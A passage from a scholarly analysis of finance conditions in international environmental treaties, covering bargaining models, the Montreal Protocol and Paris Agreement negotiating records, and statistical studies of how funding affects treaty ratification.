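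Let C be what the owner gets from cutting, E the buyer's loss if the forest goes, P the price, and δ the value of next year's gain as a fraction of this year's. Leaving aside the buyer's cost of protecting the forest, the yearly probabilities are:

- the buyer buys with probability C(1 − δ) / δ(P − C);
- the owner cuts with probability (1 − δ)P / (E − δP).

Suppose the forest is worth 10 to the owner and 40 to the buyer, the price is 20 and δ is 0.9. Each year there is an 11% chance of a sale and, if there is no sale, a 9% chance that the owner cuts. The owner eventually cuts down the forest in 42% of cases, although it is worth four times as much to the buyer. Harstad shows that the same formulas can describe the gradual sale and loss of parts of one forest, so the model does not require governments to act at random.

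The owner has a perverse incentive to make cutting more profitable. If she raises its value from 10 to 15, perhaps by building a logging road, the yearly chance of a sale rises from 11% to 33% and her expected payoff rises from 11.1 to 16.7. If she makes the forest more valuable to the buyer, she gains nothing. If she would get 5 from the standing forest, her payoff falls to 10.6 because her threat to cut is weaker. A government that can expect foreign money for restraint therefore has reason to make its polluting alternative look as profitable as possible, and no reason to develop its own benefits from restraint.

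The chance of payment, which the worked example took as fixed, may also depend on the treaty's terms. In Harstad's model, the buyer pays only because the forest is in danger. If the owner had already bound herself to keep it, he would get its benefits without paying. Similarly, donors have less reason to keep their promises once poor countries have accepted a firm duty. A finance condition makes some of the pollution cuts depend on payment, so it may raise the chance that donors pay. This is a reason to include the condition even for countries that would have signed a firm duty.

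Threats of this kind do occur. Harstad cites a January 2013 press report about villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed with the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group, to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins. One press report is thin evidence for a general theory, but the agreement made protection conditional on payment, and the villagers acted on that condition.

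Harstad considers two changes to the set-up. In the first, the buyer rents the forest year by year instead of buying it, as donors do when they pay for each year's avoided deforestation. The renter also has an incentive to wait, so renting does not solve the problem. The *Journal of Economic Theory* version, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016), finds that renting does better than buying only if cutting is very profitable and the buyer would find the forest costly to protect. The second change removes the buyer's freedom to avoid negotiating. The buyer and the owner then agree at once, so the delay depends entirely on that freedom. Donors to the Multilateral Fund have given up some of it, because they must agree on a new budget with the recipients every three years. Under the Paris Agreement, no donor has to negotiate with a government that has set a conditional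 target.

### What a shared fund does to the price

A recipient that faces several donors can also ask for more than it needs. *Funding Global Public Goods* (Bayer and Urpelainen, 2012) models one recipient and two donors. The recipient names a price for a project that benefits both donors. The donors then learn whether domestic politics allows them to pay, and decide whether to pay together through a joint fund. If they don't, either can still pay alone.

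Suppose the project costs the recipient 1 and is worth 10 to one donor and 8 to the other. Without a joint fund, neither donor will pay more than 10. With one, they will together pay up to 18, because each counts on the other's share. If both are sure to be able to pay, the recipient asks for 18 and gets it, a price that has little to do with its cost. The donors are then no better off than they would be without the project.

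Greater doubt about whether donors' politics will let them pay can lead a recipient to ask for less. If each donor has a 20% chance of being unable to pay, the recipient still does best to ask for 18, which it collects 64% of the time. Asking for 8 would succeed 96% of the time, so the higher demand prevents many projects that everyone wanted. If each donor has a 50% chance of being unable to pay, the recipient asks for 8 and succeeds 75% of the time. Less reliable donors can therefore lead to smaller demands and more finished projects.

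Donors who could commit themselves in advance would therefore refuse to set up a joint fund. Bayer and Urpelainen's remedy is a ceiling on what the fund may pay. With the 20% figure and a ceiling of 15, the recipient asks for 15 and the donors keep some of the gain. A ceiling of 11 is too low, because the recipient then prefers to ask the more willing donor alone for 10. The Multilateral Fund's standard rates per kilogram of HCFCs are ceilings of this kind.

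Bayer and Urpelainen see signs of their mechanism in the Montreal Protocol, where the Fund pays "agreed" incremental costs. They say developing countries insisted on this wording, and argue that it left room to bargain for more than the true extra cost. They concede that recipients did not extract everything, although the model implies they should. France's 1994 decision to set up its own environment fund alongside the multilateral Global Environment Facility also fits their account, but they acknowledge that a government may simply want control over its spending.

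*Does It Pay to Play?* (Bayer and Urpelainen, 2013) later modeled whether donors join a fund. Identical donors each decide whether to join, and the fund then splits the gains from a project equally with the recipient, after allowing for what each side would suffer if the talks failed. Members get some benefits that outsiders don't, such as export orders, and these benefits grow with the number of members. Outsiders still enjoy the cleaner environment.

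Fewer donors join the fund when each would suffer more damage without the project. A fund whose members badly need the project is in a weak bargaining position, so each of them would rather stay out. When the recipient would suffer more, its bargaining position is weaker and more donors join. For example, if each donor's damage is 2, the recipient's is 10 and the members' private benefit is twice the square root of their number, seven donors join. Raising the donors' damage to 3 reduces that number to four, while raising the recipient's damage to 14 instead increases it to ten.

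These results have mixed implications for finance conditions. A recipient that would gain from restraint attracts more donors in Bayer and Urpelainen's model, but in Harstad's model it does worse if it admits that it would gain. The results differ because Bayer and Urpelainen assume that the project always goes ahead, so the recipient never has to carry out a threat and no donor can stop the project by refusing to fund it.

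Ecuador's offer to leave a fifth of its oil underground, beneath the Yasuní National Park, shows the limits of that assumption. Ecuador asked foreign donors for $3.6 billion in return. In 2012 Bayer and Urpelainen treated the offer as an example of a recipient securing a large payment from a joint fund. By October 2013 the money had not come, and Ecuador's parliament had approved drilling. In the 2013 paper the same case illustrates donors' refusal to take part. It fits Harstad's model at least as well, since the donors could enjoy the untouched forest for as long as they hesitated, so it cannot show which model is right. Bayer and Urpelainen also note that aid for environmental projects with global benefits has shifted from multilateral to bilateral channels, but they call the pattern consistent with their argument and leave a full statistical test to others.

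### Promises that depend on each other

Finance conditions in national climate plans do not bind anyone else and seldom name a sum. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes commitments with exact conditions that bind every country making them. The idea comes from an agreement among American states on presidential elections, which takes effect only when enough states have joined.

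Each country passes a law with a schedule of the least it will do at each level of action by others. Every country must then do at least its part in the largest set of actions that satisfies all the schedules at once. Suppose country A offers to cut one billion tonnes of carbon for every two billion cut worldwide, up to ten billion. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut eight billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, so every condition holds and all four countries owe their cuts. If D repeals its law, the total could reach only 26 billion, so B and C owe nothing. A then has no cuts by others to match, so it owes nothing either. Smoother schedules would avoid such a sudden collapse.

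The theory assumes that countries can make binding commitments and comply with them, and that each gains when others do more but finds its own effort costly. If countries can also co-ordinate their offers, the stable results are those that no group of countries could improve on by acting separately. In these results, no country is worse off than without the deal, and no further mutual gains are possible.

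A schedule can cover money as well as emissions. In the worked example, donors would commit by law to pay 8 if the industry closes, and the reluctant country would commit by law to close it if it receives 8. Once both laws are in force, the payment is certain and the country gains 2, which removes the distrust that justified the finance condition.

However, a country that would have closed the industry anyway could submit the same schedule, and nothing in the rule would reveal this. Heitzig and his colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, that countries already acting unconditionally have less to offer. Their mechanism makes donors' promises credible, but governments still have reason to hold back what they would do unaided.

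The team says very few NDCs use conditions, but Pickering and his colleagues found them in most. The mechanism needs a precise threshold that other countries can check, and few of those conditions contain one.

### Tests with simulated and human players

Heitzig and his colleagues tested the mechanism on computer-simulated countries that learned by trial and error. In one simple version, two countries choose how much of their emissions to cut. Without an agreement, each cuts 30%. Their combined payoff would be highest if each cut 60%, rising from 1.442 to 1.496, or about 4%. In simulations of this kind of game, the learning countries did significantly better with conditional commitments than without negotiations, but they did not reach the outcome predicted by the theory and sometimes cut more than was worthwhile. The team suspects that the learning method was too weak. Results from a fuller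 model of the climate and the world economy were mixed, and the team chose not to rely on them. All the simulations assumed full compliance.

The theory extends work by Andreas Reischmann and Joerg Oechssler, who in 2018 published experimental evidence on a simpler mechanism in which people make conditional contributions to a public good. Their experiment is relevant to conditional pledges among contributors, but a finance condition involves a recipient who may know better than the donor what restraint is worth and who can lose the payment by acting early.

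An experiment on that relationship could use the numbers in the worked example. Some players would privately learn that restraint brings them 4, others that it brings them 12, and the chance of payment would vary from round to round. If players consider only average gains, those with a benefit of 4 should refuse a firm duty when that chance is below 75%, and those with a benefit of 12 should begin to hold out for money once it passes 20%. Players who dislike risk would want more than a 75% chance before accepting a firm duty, which makes the finance condition more useful for attracting members. They would also take the certain gain of 2 more often instead of gambling on 10, which makes delay less common than the simple arithmetic implies.

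## Why the conditions were written: the negotiating records

In the game models, a government can hold out for money because the other side needs it to act. China and India were in that position between 1987 and 1990, when they stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and its members wanted them to join. The drafts and treaty texts of those years contain the terms on which they eventually entered.

### Time and general words in 1987

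The 1987 Protocol gave developing countries extra time and a loose promise of help. Under the original Article 5, reproduced in UNEP's *Special situation of developing countries*, the parties undertook to "facilitate" access to safer chemicals and technology, and to facilitate subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for developing countries that switched to them. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, a 1992 law student article, therefore goes too far in saying that the original treaty did not mention financial assistance. But the treaty created no fund and required no country to pay a particular sum, and the undertaking fell on every party, including the poor ones.

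India and China stayed out of the 1987 treaty even though its ten-year delay was generous. At the cap of 0.3 kilograms per head, India, with about 850 million people, could have used some 255,000 tonnes a year, roughly 25 times the 10,000 tons that Talbot gives as its output in 1990. After the ten years, the treaty required only a 50 percent cut.

Talbot gives two reasons for the conditions: developing countries wanted to modernise cheaply, and they thought the industrialised countries, which had caused the problem, should bear the whole cost of their joining. China and India had already invested heavily in technology that used CFCs. The refrigerant CFC-11 cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, and forecasters expected HFC-134a, a substitute, to cost $3 a pound in 1994. At those prices, replacing India's output pound for pound would have cost about $55 million more a year, not counting new equipment.

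The members could not ignore India and China. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites an estimate from the time that the two countries alone would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. But persuading them to join on the 1987 terms would not have solved the problem. Talbot reports that if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia had signed and used the full ten-year delay, CFC production would have more than doubled. The members needed these countries to join and also to want fewer CFCs, which a longer delay could not achieve but money for substitutes might.

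### The London bargain

In June 1990 representatives of sixty countries met in London to renegotiate the Protocol. Gallagher, who attended as legal adviser to the Australian youth delegation, recalls in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (1992) that few people there underestimated the stakes. The meeting would set the pattern for later environmental talks between rich and poor countries.

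A month earlier, UNEP's executive director had circulated proposals for a fund, which appear in UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990). The proposals already included payment of agreed incremental costs and a committee with equal numbers from each side and a chair that would rotate between them. The fund would run for three years from January 1991 and add to existing aid instead of replacing it.

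The draft also contained an early version of the finance condition, which made the "obligation" of developing countries to meet the timetable "subject to" finance and the transfer of technology. The draft listed the technology in detail, including what a country would need to manufacture the substitutes and their raw materials itself. Recipients would therefore have had a claim to an industry of their own, not just to imported chemicals.

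The adopted clause, in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), differs in three ways. First, developing countries' capacity to comply, and their compliance, "will depend upon" finance and technology, but the obligation itself no longer does. Second, a general reference to a new article on technology transfer replaced the detailed list. Third, governments added the Article 5(6) letter and its temporary protection. Developing countries gave up a clause that might have cancelled their duty and received a safe way to complain. Neither text records who asked for the changes, but donors had the most to gain from the narrower wording.

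The same negotiation changed the voting rules. Under the 1987 rules, parties could tighten the timetable only with the support of countries that accounted for at least half of all consumption, which favoured the big industrial users. The London text instead required separate majorities of Article 5 parties and of other parties, which let developing countries block faster cuts.

Donors needed protection too, because the draft would have let a two-thirds majority set the fund's budget if consensus failed. The draft's appendix lists 30 developed states and 26 developing ones among the parties, so neither group could have set the budget alone in 1990. But if the fund brought in the rest of the developing world, the recipients would soon have had enough votes to decide how much donors paid. Governments adopted the same separate majorities for decisions about the fund, which DeSombre thinks helped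 to convince each side that the other could not control the money.

Other parts of the draft also reflect the fear of an open-ended bill. The fund could commit only money it had already received, and if contributions fell short, the executive director could cut the budget. Applicants had to propose the cheapest effective option and subtract any savings. The United States' share stayed at 25%, although scaling up every donor's United Nations assessment proportionally would have raised it to about 28%. The draft left the total blank. The parties settled on $160 million for the three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined.

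These safeguards limited a donor's liability to its share of the budget, and the finance condition let a recipient plead inadequate finance once the budget ran out. If the phase-out had cost more than donors had agreed to pay, neither side would have had a firm duty under the treaty to cover the difference, and the ozone layer would have suffered.

DeSombre reports that the United States at first opposed any fund because it feared setting a precedent, and that negotiators explicitly tried to avoid setting one. Some of the London wording appears to come from those efforts. The new preamble describes the sum needed as "predictable" and ozone depletion as a "scientifically established problem" on which the money could be expected to make a substantial difference. A donor could argue that none of this was true of climate change. Article 10(10) of the Protocol also provides that the financial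 mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues.

### Why China and India joined

China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. DeSombre writes that China joined immediately after the London meeting, a slight overstatement given the gap of almost a year. But Talbot cites a *Financial Times* headline from 29 June 1990, the meeting's last day, reporting that Peking was already set to sign.

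DeSombre credits the fund, arguing that members had already tried two other inducements, the delay and the ban on trade with countries outside the treaty, and that neither had been enough. The trade ban worked on countries that used CFCs but did not make them, since joining was the obvious way to keep their supply. China and India made their own and could have sold to each other and to other outsiders, and a large enough group of outsiders would have made the ban pointless. Among developing countries that produced ozone-depleting chemicals, only Mexico signed at the start.

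The list of parties in UNEP's draft partly fits this account. Twenty-six developing countries had joined before the fund existed, which shows that most early members did not need it, and many of them had no CFC industry to protect. Brazil is harder to explain. DeSombre says that it joined in 1992, but it already appears on the May 1990 list. It may have accepted the London changes in 1992. If so, a large developing country joined while the fund was still under discussion, perhaps because it expected the talks to succeed.

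The trade ban is harder to dismiss than DeSombre allows, because it had barely begun in 1990. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members on 1 January 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them on 1 January 1993. India joined about six months before the second date. India's absence in 1990 is therefore weak evidence that the ban would not have persuaded it to join by 1993.

The parties also made the ban stricter in London. They were to list products containing CFCs by 1992 and then stop buying them from outsiders, which could have shut a country that hoped to export refrigerators out of its best markets. They also agreed to discourage exports of the relevant technology to outsiders. The ban now covered the chemicals added in London, such as carbon tetrachloride, and a state that had not accepted the limits on a chemical counted as an outsider for that chemical. A government therefore could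 not join only the weaker 1987 version and keep trading freely in the new chemicals. Article 5 parties in good standing kept a source of supply, because developed countries could exceed their own limits on these chemicals by 10% to 15% of past output to meet those parties' basic needs.

The delay cannot by itself explain why China and India changed their minds, because it was ten years both before and after London. The duties that followed the delay had become heavier, since the parties now required CFCs to end altogether. That should have put China and India off, but they joined anyway, so something else must have outweighed the heavier duties.

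Scientific evidence may have been part of the reason. In 1988 a NASA-sponsored panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned by between 1.7% and 3% from 1969 to 1986 over a band of latitudes that included China. Talbot notes that governments had only a theory linking CFCs to the damage when they negotiated the original treaty. In 1990 Chinese officials could see that their own population was at risk, which they could not see in 1987.

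The record therefore supports the view that the London package as a whole brought in the two largest holdouts, with the money as its most conspicuous new part. Zhao's finding that access to the fund was a major reason for China's ratification also supports this view. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the effect came from the finance condition in Article 5(5), since the same meeting produced both the condition and the fund.

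The order of events slightly favours the fund over Article 5(5) as the reason China and India joined. The fund began work in 1991 under an interim decision, whereas Article 5(5) had no legal force until the London Amendment took effect in August 1992, after both countries had joined. They could still have relied on a clause they expected to take effect soon. In the worked example, the clause makes a difference only to a government that doubts the donors will pay. A cautious government might have valued it in 1991, when the donors had no record by which to judge them. DeSombre attributes the accessions to the fund without separating its effect from the clause's.

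### The clause in the climate convention

American efforts to limit the precedent failed within two years. Governments adopted the climate convention on 9 May 1992 and opened the Convention on Biological Diversity for signature on 5 June. Both treaties promise aid for the extra costs of compliance and contain a finance condition.

Developing countries negotiated as a bloc, the Group of 77 and China, and only they gained from the clause. Its wording is nearly identical in two treaties, which suggests a shared demand rather than one delegation's idea. However, the adopted texts do not name the governments that proposed it, and neither does DeSombre.

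She sees the biodiversity clause as going a step beyond the ozone precedent by making duties contingent on the money, and as a clear response to possible shortfalls or delays in the ozone fund. The dates do not fit this well, because governments had already agreed to make compliance depend on finance in Article 5(5), before any donor had paid or defaulted. Slow payments in 1991 may have made recipients more determined to get the clause again, but cannot have given them the idea.

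We must also infer what donors thought they were conceding, and the best guide is what they kept. Under Article 4(3) of the climate convention, they pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of measures that the recipient and the fund have both accepted. Donors promised no total, set no scale of assessments, and agreed to no three-year budget like the ozone fund's. In London they had accepted ozone costs that they could estimate, whereas for climate change they accepted the principle of paying and kept control of the amount.

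Donors probably saw little risk in Article 4(7) itself. Developing countries accepted no emission limits in 1992, so if the money did not come, donors stood to lose only some reports and national programmes. The absence of limits may also explain why Article 4(7) has no counterpart to the Montreal letter, which suspends non-compliance proceedings. The climate convention had no such proceedings to suspend.

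The clause became expensive later, once developed countries wanted poorer ones to limit emissions too, because it would then cover the whole effort instead of little more than paperwork. DeSombre warned in 2000 that the precedent might encourage developing countries to forgo action they would otherwise have taken, because they could persuade others to pay for it. She also pointed out that the ozone fund was small compared with what climate change would require.

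### How the wording changed in Paris

That was the situation when governments negotiated the Paris Agreement in 2015. Readers can follow the clause almost day by day through the successive drafts. Open Knowledge, a group that promotes open data, published side-by-side comparisons of them, using material from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Article 2 bis of the 23 October draft stated, in wording close to Article 4(7), that how far developing countries carried out the agreement would depend on how well developed countries kept their commitments on finance, technology and training. The only alternative was to omit the article ("No text"). By 4 December, in the first week of the conference, the sentence was in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed. The same draft contained an option under which developed countries would meet their own emissions targets "without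 any conditions".

The draft of 9 December had two rival versions. One kept the old sentence, and the other said the extent of developing countries' efforts would "depend on the extent of support they receive", as the comparison by Open Knowledge shows. The new version was milder because it spoke of efforts instead of carrying out the agreement, but it was also broader. The old sentence let recipients complain only if developed countries had failed to keep their commitments, whereas under the new one a small amount of aid would count even if no donor was at fault.

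According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 December 2015* (2015), Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who presided over the conference, had ministers discuss differentiation, finance and ambition in a single meeting that night. Governments could therefore trade concessions on money for concessions on emissions. The next draft, in UNFCCC's *Bozza daccordo Cop21 10 dicembre 2015* (2015), no longer contained the old sentence. One version of Article 2 bis still made the ambition of developing countries' plans depend on support. The other stated only that more support "will allow for higher ambition", a phrase that now also appeared in the article on emissions cuts.

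| Draft | What would depend on support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | How far developing countries carry out the agreement | One option, against no article at all |
| 4 December | The same | The same, now in brackets |
| 9 December | Either the extent of their efforts, or how far they carry out the agreement | Two rival options |
| 10 December | Either the ambition of their plans, or nothing, since more support only "will allow for higher ambition" | Two rival options |
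| 12 December | Nothing, since more support "will allow for higher ambition" | Adopted |

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, after further consultations on 10 and 11 December, the French presidency presented the final text on the morning of 12 December. Over seven weeks, the clause had changed from a condition on the whole agreement to a statement that financial support helps.

Donors had reason to prefer the observation to a condition. If developing countries' duties had depended on finance, any dispute over whether donors had provided the $100 billion a year they had promised would also have become a dispute over whether those countries had to act. The draft of 10 December still had brackets around a paragraph that urged donors to produce a "concrete roadmap" for reaching that total.

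Recipients gave up less than the table suggests. Many developing countries had submitted their climate plans before the conference, and some, including Indonesia, had already made part of their target conditional. Although recipients lost a clause that would have covered them all, these countries kept the conditions they had written for themselves.

### Demands and bluffs

Drafts are good evidence of what governments asked for and when they stopped asking, but not of who asked, because bracketed text does not name the governments that proposed it. The decisive talks also often have no public record. *New revised text for Paris outcome to be issued*, by Raman and Hilary, reported that the presidency's consultations of 9 December ran from midnight until 5 a.m. and that observers could not attend. Someone who attended might know which delegation conceded and what it got in return.

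Drafts also do not show which demands a government would have dropped. A government willing to join without funding still had reason to say in 1989 that it needed money, as the willing country in the worked example shows. China and India could expect their bargaining power to grow with their CFC industries. Their refusal to join could have reflected a real inability to pay, a belief that rich countries should pay, or a bluff. A government's internal papers might distinguish these explanations by showing what officials advised ministers to accept.

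Paris comes closer to testing whether countries would have stayed out without a finance condition, because there the demand failed. Some governments pressed for a treaty-wide condition until at least 10 December and did not get it, yet nearly every developing country joined the agreement. Those governments wanted the clause but could do without it. The result is only a rough guide to London, since joining the Paris Agreement required little because its targets do not bind, whereas China and India would have had to close factories. Donors agreed to pay in 1990, so nobody found out whether the two countries would have held out until the export ban took effect in 1993.

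## Ratification statistics and what they show about funding

Because researchers can't rerun the London meeting without the fund, they test whether countries are more likely to join treaties that offer money. Political scientists have done this for hundreds of environmental treaties by counting ratifications, the formal decisions, usually by a legislature, that bind a country to what its negotiators agreed. The results suggest that money attracts members, which is part of the participation claim, but they don't show whether a finance condition attracts more members than money alone.

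### How a ratification model works

The researcher starts with a table that has one row for every year in which a country could have joined a treaty. The row for India, the Montreal Protocol and 1989 would record that India did not join that year, what the treaty demanded and offered, and facts about India such as its income and form of government. A common way to estimate the chance of ratification in each row is the equation

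ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bF + cX

Here p is the chance that the country ratifies in that year. F is 1 if the treaty has some feature, such as a fund, and 0 if it doesn't. X stands for the other variables in the row, each with its own coefficient. Fitting the equation to the record of ratifications gives the values of a, b and c. The odds of ratifying are p / (1 − p), and the feature multiplies those odds by e to the power b.

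Suppose a country has a 1% chance of ratifying a treaty in any year, and b is 0.91. The odds rise about two and a half times, which takes the yearly chance to about 2.4%. Over twenty years, the chance that the country joins rises from 18% to 39%. (This holds the yearly chance constant, whereas in practice it falls as a treaty gets older.)

If treaties with funds also differ from the others in ways that X leaves out, the estimate b includes the effect of those differences.

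### Treaties with a fund

Mohrenberg, Koubi and Bernauer (2019), in *Effects of funding mechanisms on participation in multilateral environmental agreements*, studied the decisions of 154 countries on 178 treaties between 1950 and 2011. They reasoned that a fund can attract countries but also deter them, because somebody has to pay into it. The data supported their hypotheses that countries are more likely to join a treaty that has a fund, particularly if contributions are voluntary and if the fund pays only a select group of members. They advise treaty designers who want as many members as possible to set up a formal fund with both features.

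The team read each treaty to decide whether it had a fund. They counted a treaty as having none if it only allows its members to create one later, as the agreement on African-Eurasian waterbirds does. The distinction is unclear, though, because their example of voluntary contributions comes from an agreement on albatrosses and petrels, which also says only that the members "may establish" a fund.

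To check rival explanations, they controlled for more general promises of financial or technical help, so that the estimate for funds would not just reflect the appeal of any promised aid. They also ran the analysis on only those treaties that every UN member can join. Because they had assumed that each country's rules for approving treaties stayed the same, they ran it again without countries whose political regime had changed. Several codings of treaty features stopped in 2000, and the team had carried them forward to 2011. Dropping the later years did not affect the main findings. The journal corrected some mistakes in the text, tables and figure in November 2019.

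The Multilateral Fund follows the team's advice in paying only Article 5 parties, but its contributions follow a fixed scale, and the team uses the London Amendment as its example of mandatory contributions. Even so, every UN member has joined the Protocol. The advice is based on an average across many treaties, most of which ask much less of their members than the Protocol does.

Voluntary contributions also make the money less dependable. A treaty that relies on them and makes its duties conditional on finance might therefore attract many members but require little of them, because the duties would seldom take effect.

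*Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, 2020), a companion study by members of the same team, gives an idea of the scale. It mainly examines whether countries are readier to join treaties that admit non-governmental groups, but it also records whether each treaty promises assistance, though not funds. Its data cover the same numbers of countries and treaties, in 610,152 rows. In the appendix, assistance for developing countries has a coefficient of 0.91, the figure in the example above. Assistance open to all members has a coefficient of 0.53, which corresponds to 70% higher odds of ratification.

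These estimates are based on few treaties. Only 6% of the rows in the data concern a treaty with assistance for developing countries. In an analysis of only the 42 treaties that admit non-governmental groups, this assistance had the largest simulated effect of any feature, adding 18 percentage points to the chance of ratification. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 46.

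### Assistance compared with other features

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the common view that treaties which ask more of their members attract fewer of them. They compared assistance with features that might put countries off, coding each feature as present or absent. For each of 211 global treaties and protocols, they measured how many countries had ratified by 2006, allowing for how long the treaty had been open.

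The table below sets their estimates beside those of the companion study. One set gives the change in the number of members and the other the change in each country's yearly odds of joining, so only the direction and rough order of the estimates are comparable. An asterisk marks an estimate that chance could easily explain.

| Treaty feature | Change in number of ratifications (211 treaties) | Change in yearly odds of ratifying (178 treaties) |
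|---|---|---|
| Specific targets | −30% | −2%* |
| Monitoring | +6%* | +22%, coded together with enforcement |
| Enforcement | +6%* | As for monitoring |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +4%* |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +70% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +148% |

Assistance for developing countries has by far the largest figure in both columns. The 648% increase cannot apply literally to most treaties, because a treaty with 30 members would have to grow to 224, which is more than the number of countries. The figure is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

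The estimates suggest that assistance more than offsets the lower participation associated with specific targets. In the model, a treaty with both attracts about five times as many members as a treaty with neither (0.70 × 7.48 ≈ 5.2). But the model assumes that the two effects multiply. Bernauer and his colleagues did not test whether assistance matters more when duties are heavy, as the participation claim implies. If money brings countries into treaties they would otherwise refuse, it should have the most effect where limits are costly and little effect where a treaty requires only reports.

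The study's best evidence that the money itself mattered is that assistance had a stronger effect on ratification among the poorest 10% and the poorest 25% of countries. If treaties with assistance were simply more famous, we would expect rich countries to join them more often too.

Fame may still explain part of the effect. The paper compares predicted and actual ratifications for several well-known treaties, five of which offer assistance to developing countries. All five did better than predicted, even with the aid taken into account:

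- the climate convention had 170 ratifications, against a prediction of 118;
- the desertification convention had 161, against 106;
- the Kyoto Protocol had 109, against 64;
- the Montreal Protocol had 164, against 145;
- the Law of the Sea convention had 115, against 95.

Bernauer and his colleagues explain the gap for the two climate treaties by saying that treaties on shared global problems usually attract fewer members, and these two were exceptions. Another possible explanation is that all five treaties came out of large UN negotiations that few governments wanted to be seen to snub. If so, the model omits a reason countries join this kind of treaty and overstates the effect of assistance.

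The evidence that strict limits deter countries from ratifying is less consistent. In an earlier draft by Bernauer and colleagues, specific obligations had a small effect that could have been chance, while assistance already had a strong one. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, found that "hard" treaties did deter ratification across 162 countries and 220 treaties, as did national rules requiring a legislative supermajority. This matters for the participation claim because countries that don't mind strict limits need no money to accept them. But negotiators may leave out limits they expect to drive countries away, so the limits that remain may deter countries less than the ones left out. Bernauer and his colleagues accept that they probably underestimated the deterrent effect for this reason.

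### The Montreal Protocol in the data

Some statistical studies cover a single treaty. *Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003), for example, examines the Montreal Protocol. According to the draft by Bernauer and colleagues, such studies explain ratification mainly by countries' characteristics, and in a few cases by what other countries have already done. They can help show whether richer or more democratic countries join earlier. But the Montreal Protocol offers every Article 5 party the same fund and finance condition, so comparing those parties at one moment cannot show what either contributed to ratification.

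A comparison of ratifications before and after 1990 would be more useful, because the London Amendment of that year created both the Multilateral Fund and the finance condition. The 2013 study could not make this comparison, because Bernauer and his colleagues counted each treaty's ratifications only once, in 2006, and left out amendments on the grounds that most change little. Their data therefore record the Protocol as one treaty with assistance and 164 ratifications. But UNEP's list of May 1990 already had 56 states on it, so about a third of those ratifications came before the fund existed.

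The remaining 108 are hard to attribute to the fund alone, because the trade ban tightened in the same years and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia created new states that could join. Countries that produced CFCs had the most to lose and should have responded most to money, but the record above covers only four such developing countries, too few for a statistical test. Two joined before the fund was created and two joined after.

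### Funds and finance conditions look the same

None of these studies distinguishes treaties that offer money from treaties that make duties depend on it. The climate convention does both, but the studies would classify it the same way without Article 4(7), because it would still promise assistance. The estimates of +648% and +148% might therefore include an effect from finance conditions, but nobody can tell how large it is.

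The nearest evidence concerns flexibility provisions, which soften a commitment. In a 2008 study of the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, von Stein argued that treaty designers have to "deter defection without deterring participation", and that flexibility mechanisms help them do so. The draft by Bernauer and colleagues describes her results as partly supportive. A finance condition also softens a commitment, so one would expect it to attract members too, but von Stein did not isolate its effect.

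Another difficulty is that negotiators promise assistance when they need poor countries to join, and they also lobby hardest for those treaties, so the effect of the assistance is hard to separate from that of the lobbying. Bernauer and his colleagues raise this problem and offer two replies. If designers tailored treaties to suit everybody, ratifications would hardly vary, yet they range from 1 to 180 per treaty. And if powerful countries had shaped the treaties to suit themselves, the results should differ between strong and weak countries, but the main results did not.

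These replies rule out only the extreme cases. Designers who guess right half the time would still bias the estimates. A proper correction would need, for each feature, an outside factor that affects whether negotiators include it but has no other effect on who joins. According to the paper, finding eight such factors seems impossible.

The companion study controls for whether a country took part in negotiating a treaty. Countries that did had more than five times the odds of ratifying, a larger effect than that of any assistance clause. The coefficient for assistance was still 0.91 with this control, so it does not merely reflect participation in the negotiations. But the control does not solve the problem, because it cannot show why negotiators included assistance in the treaty.

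Researchers on treaty compliance have long argued about a similar problem. *Do treaties constrain or screen*, an article about a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund can accept, points out that if states sign only under certain conditions, those conditions may explain their later compliance. Standard methods are still biased if researchers can't observe some of these conditions. *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that the choice to sign is itself informative, because commitments are burdensome and generally only a government that intends to comply would make one.

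A government can ratify a treaty without intending to do much if the treaty requires nothing of it until it receives funding, so its ratification is weaker evidence of its plans than ratification of a firm duty would be. Counting all ratifications equally therefore overstates governments' commitment to treaties with this kind of funding condition.

### Data that could test the condition

Later research covers other design features. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) studies the effect of exit clauses on signature. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) examines rules that let a treaty take effect only once enough countries have joined. No study up to 2026 appears to have coded finance conditions specifically.

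A dataset of how treaties link duties to money would need a scale for the wording instead of a yes or no, and separate entries for amendments. The lowest level would cover treaties with no such link. The second would cover treaties that only observe that support helps, as the Paris Agreement does. The third would cover treaties that use the words "will depend on" without a procedure, as the climate convention does, and the highest would cover those that combine the same words with the Montreal system of notice and temporary protection. InforMEA's *Financial mechanisms*, a page on a UN treaty portal that tags the relevant articles, would be a starting point. Matz's *Environmental Financing* separates money meant to help countries comply from compensation and from ordinary development aid, a distinction that existing codings mostly do not make clearly.

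Researchers would also have to record what donors had paid by each year and estimate what compliance would cost each country, for example from its CFC output before it joined. They could then test the worked example's prediction that when donors fall behind, governments become less willing to join treaties that combine a fund with firm duties, but not treaties in which the duties lapse without payment. If recruitment to both kinds fell equally, the finance condition would not be what attracts members.

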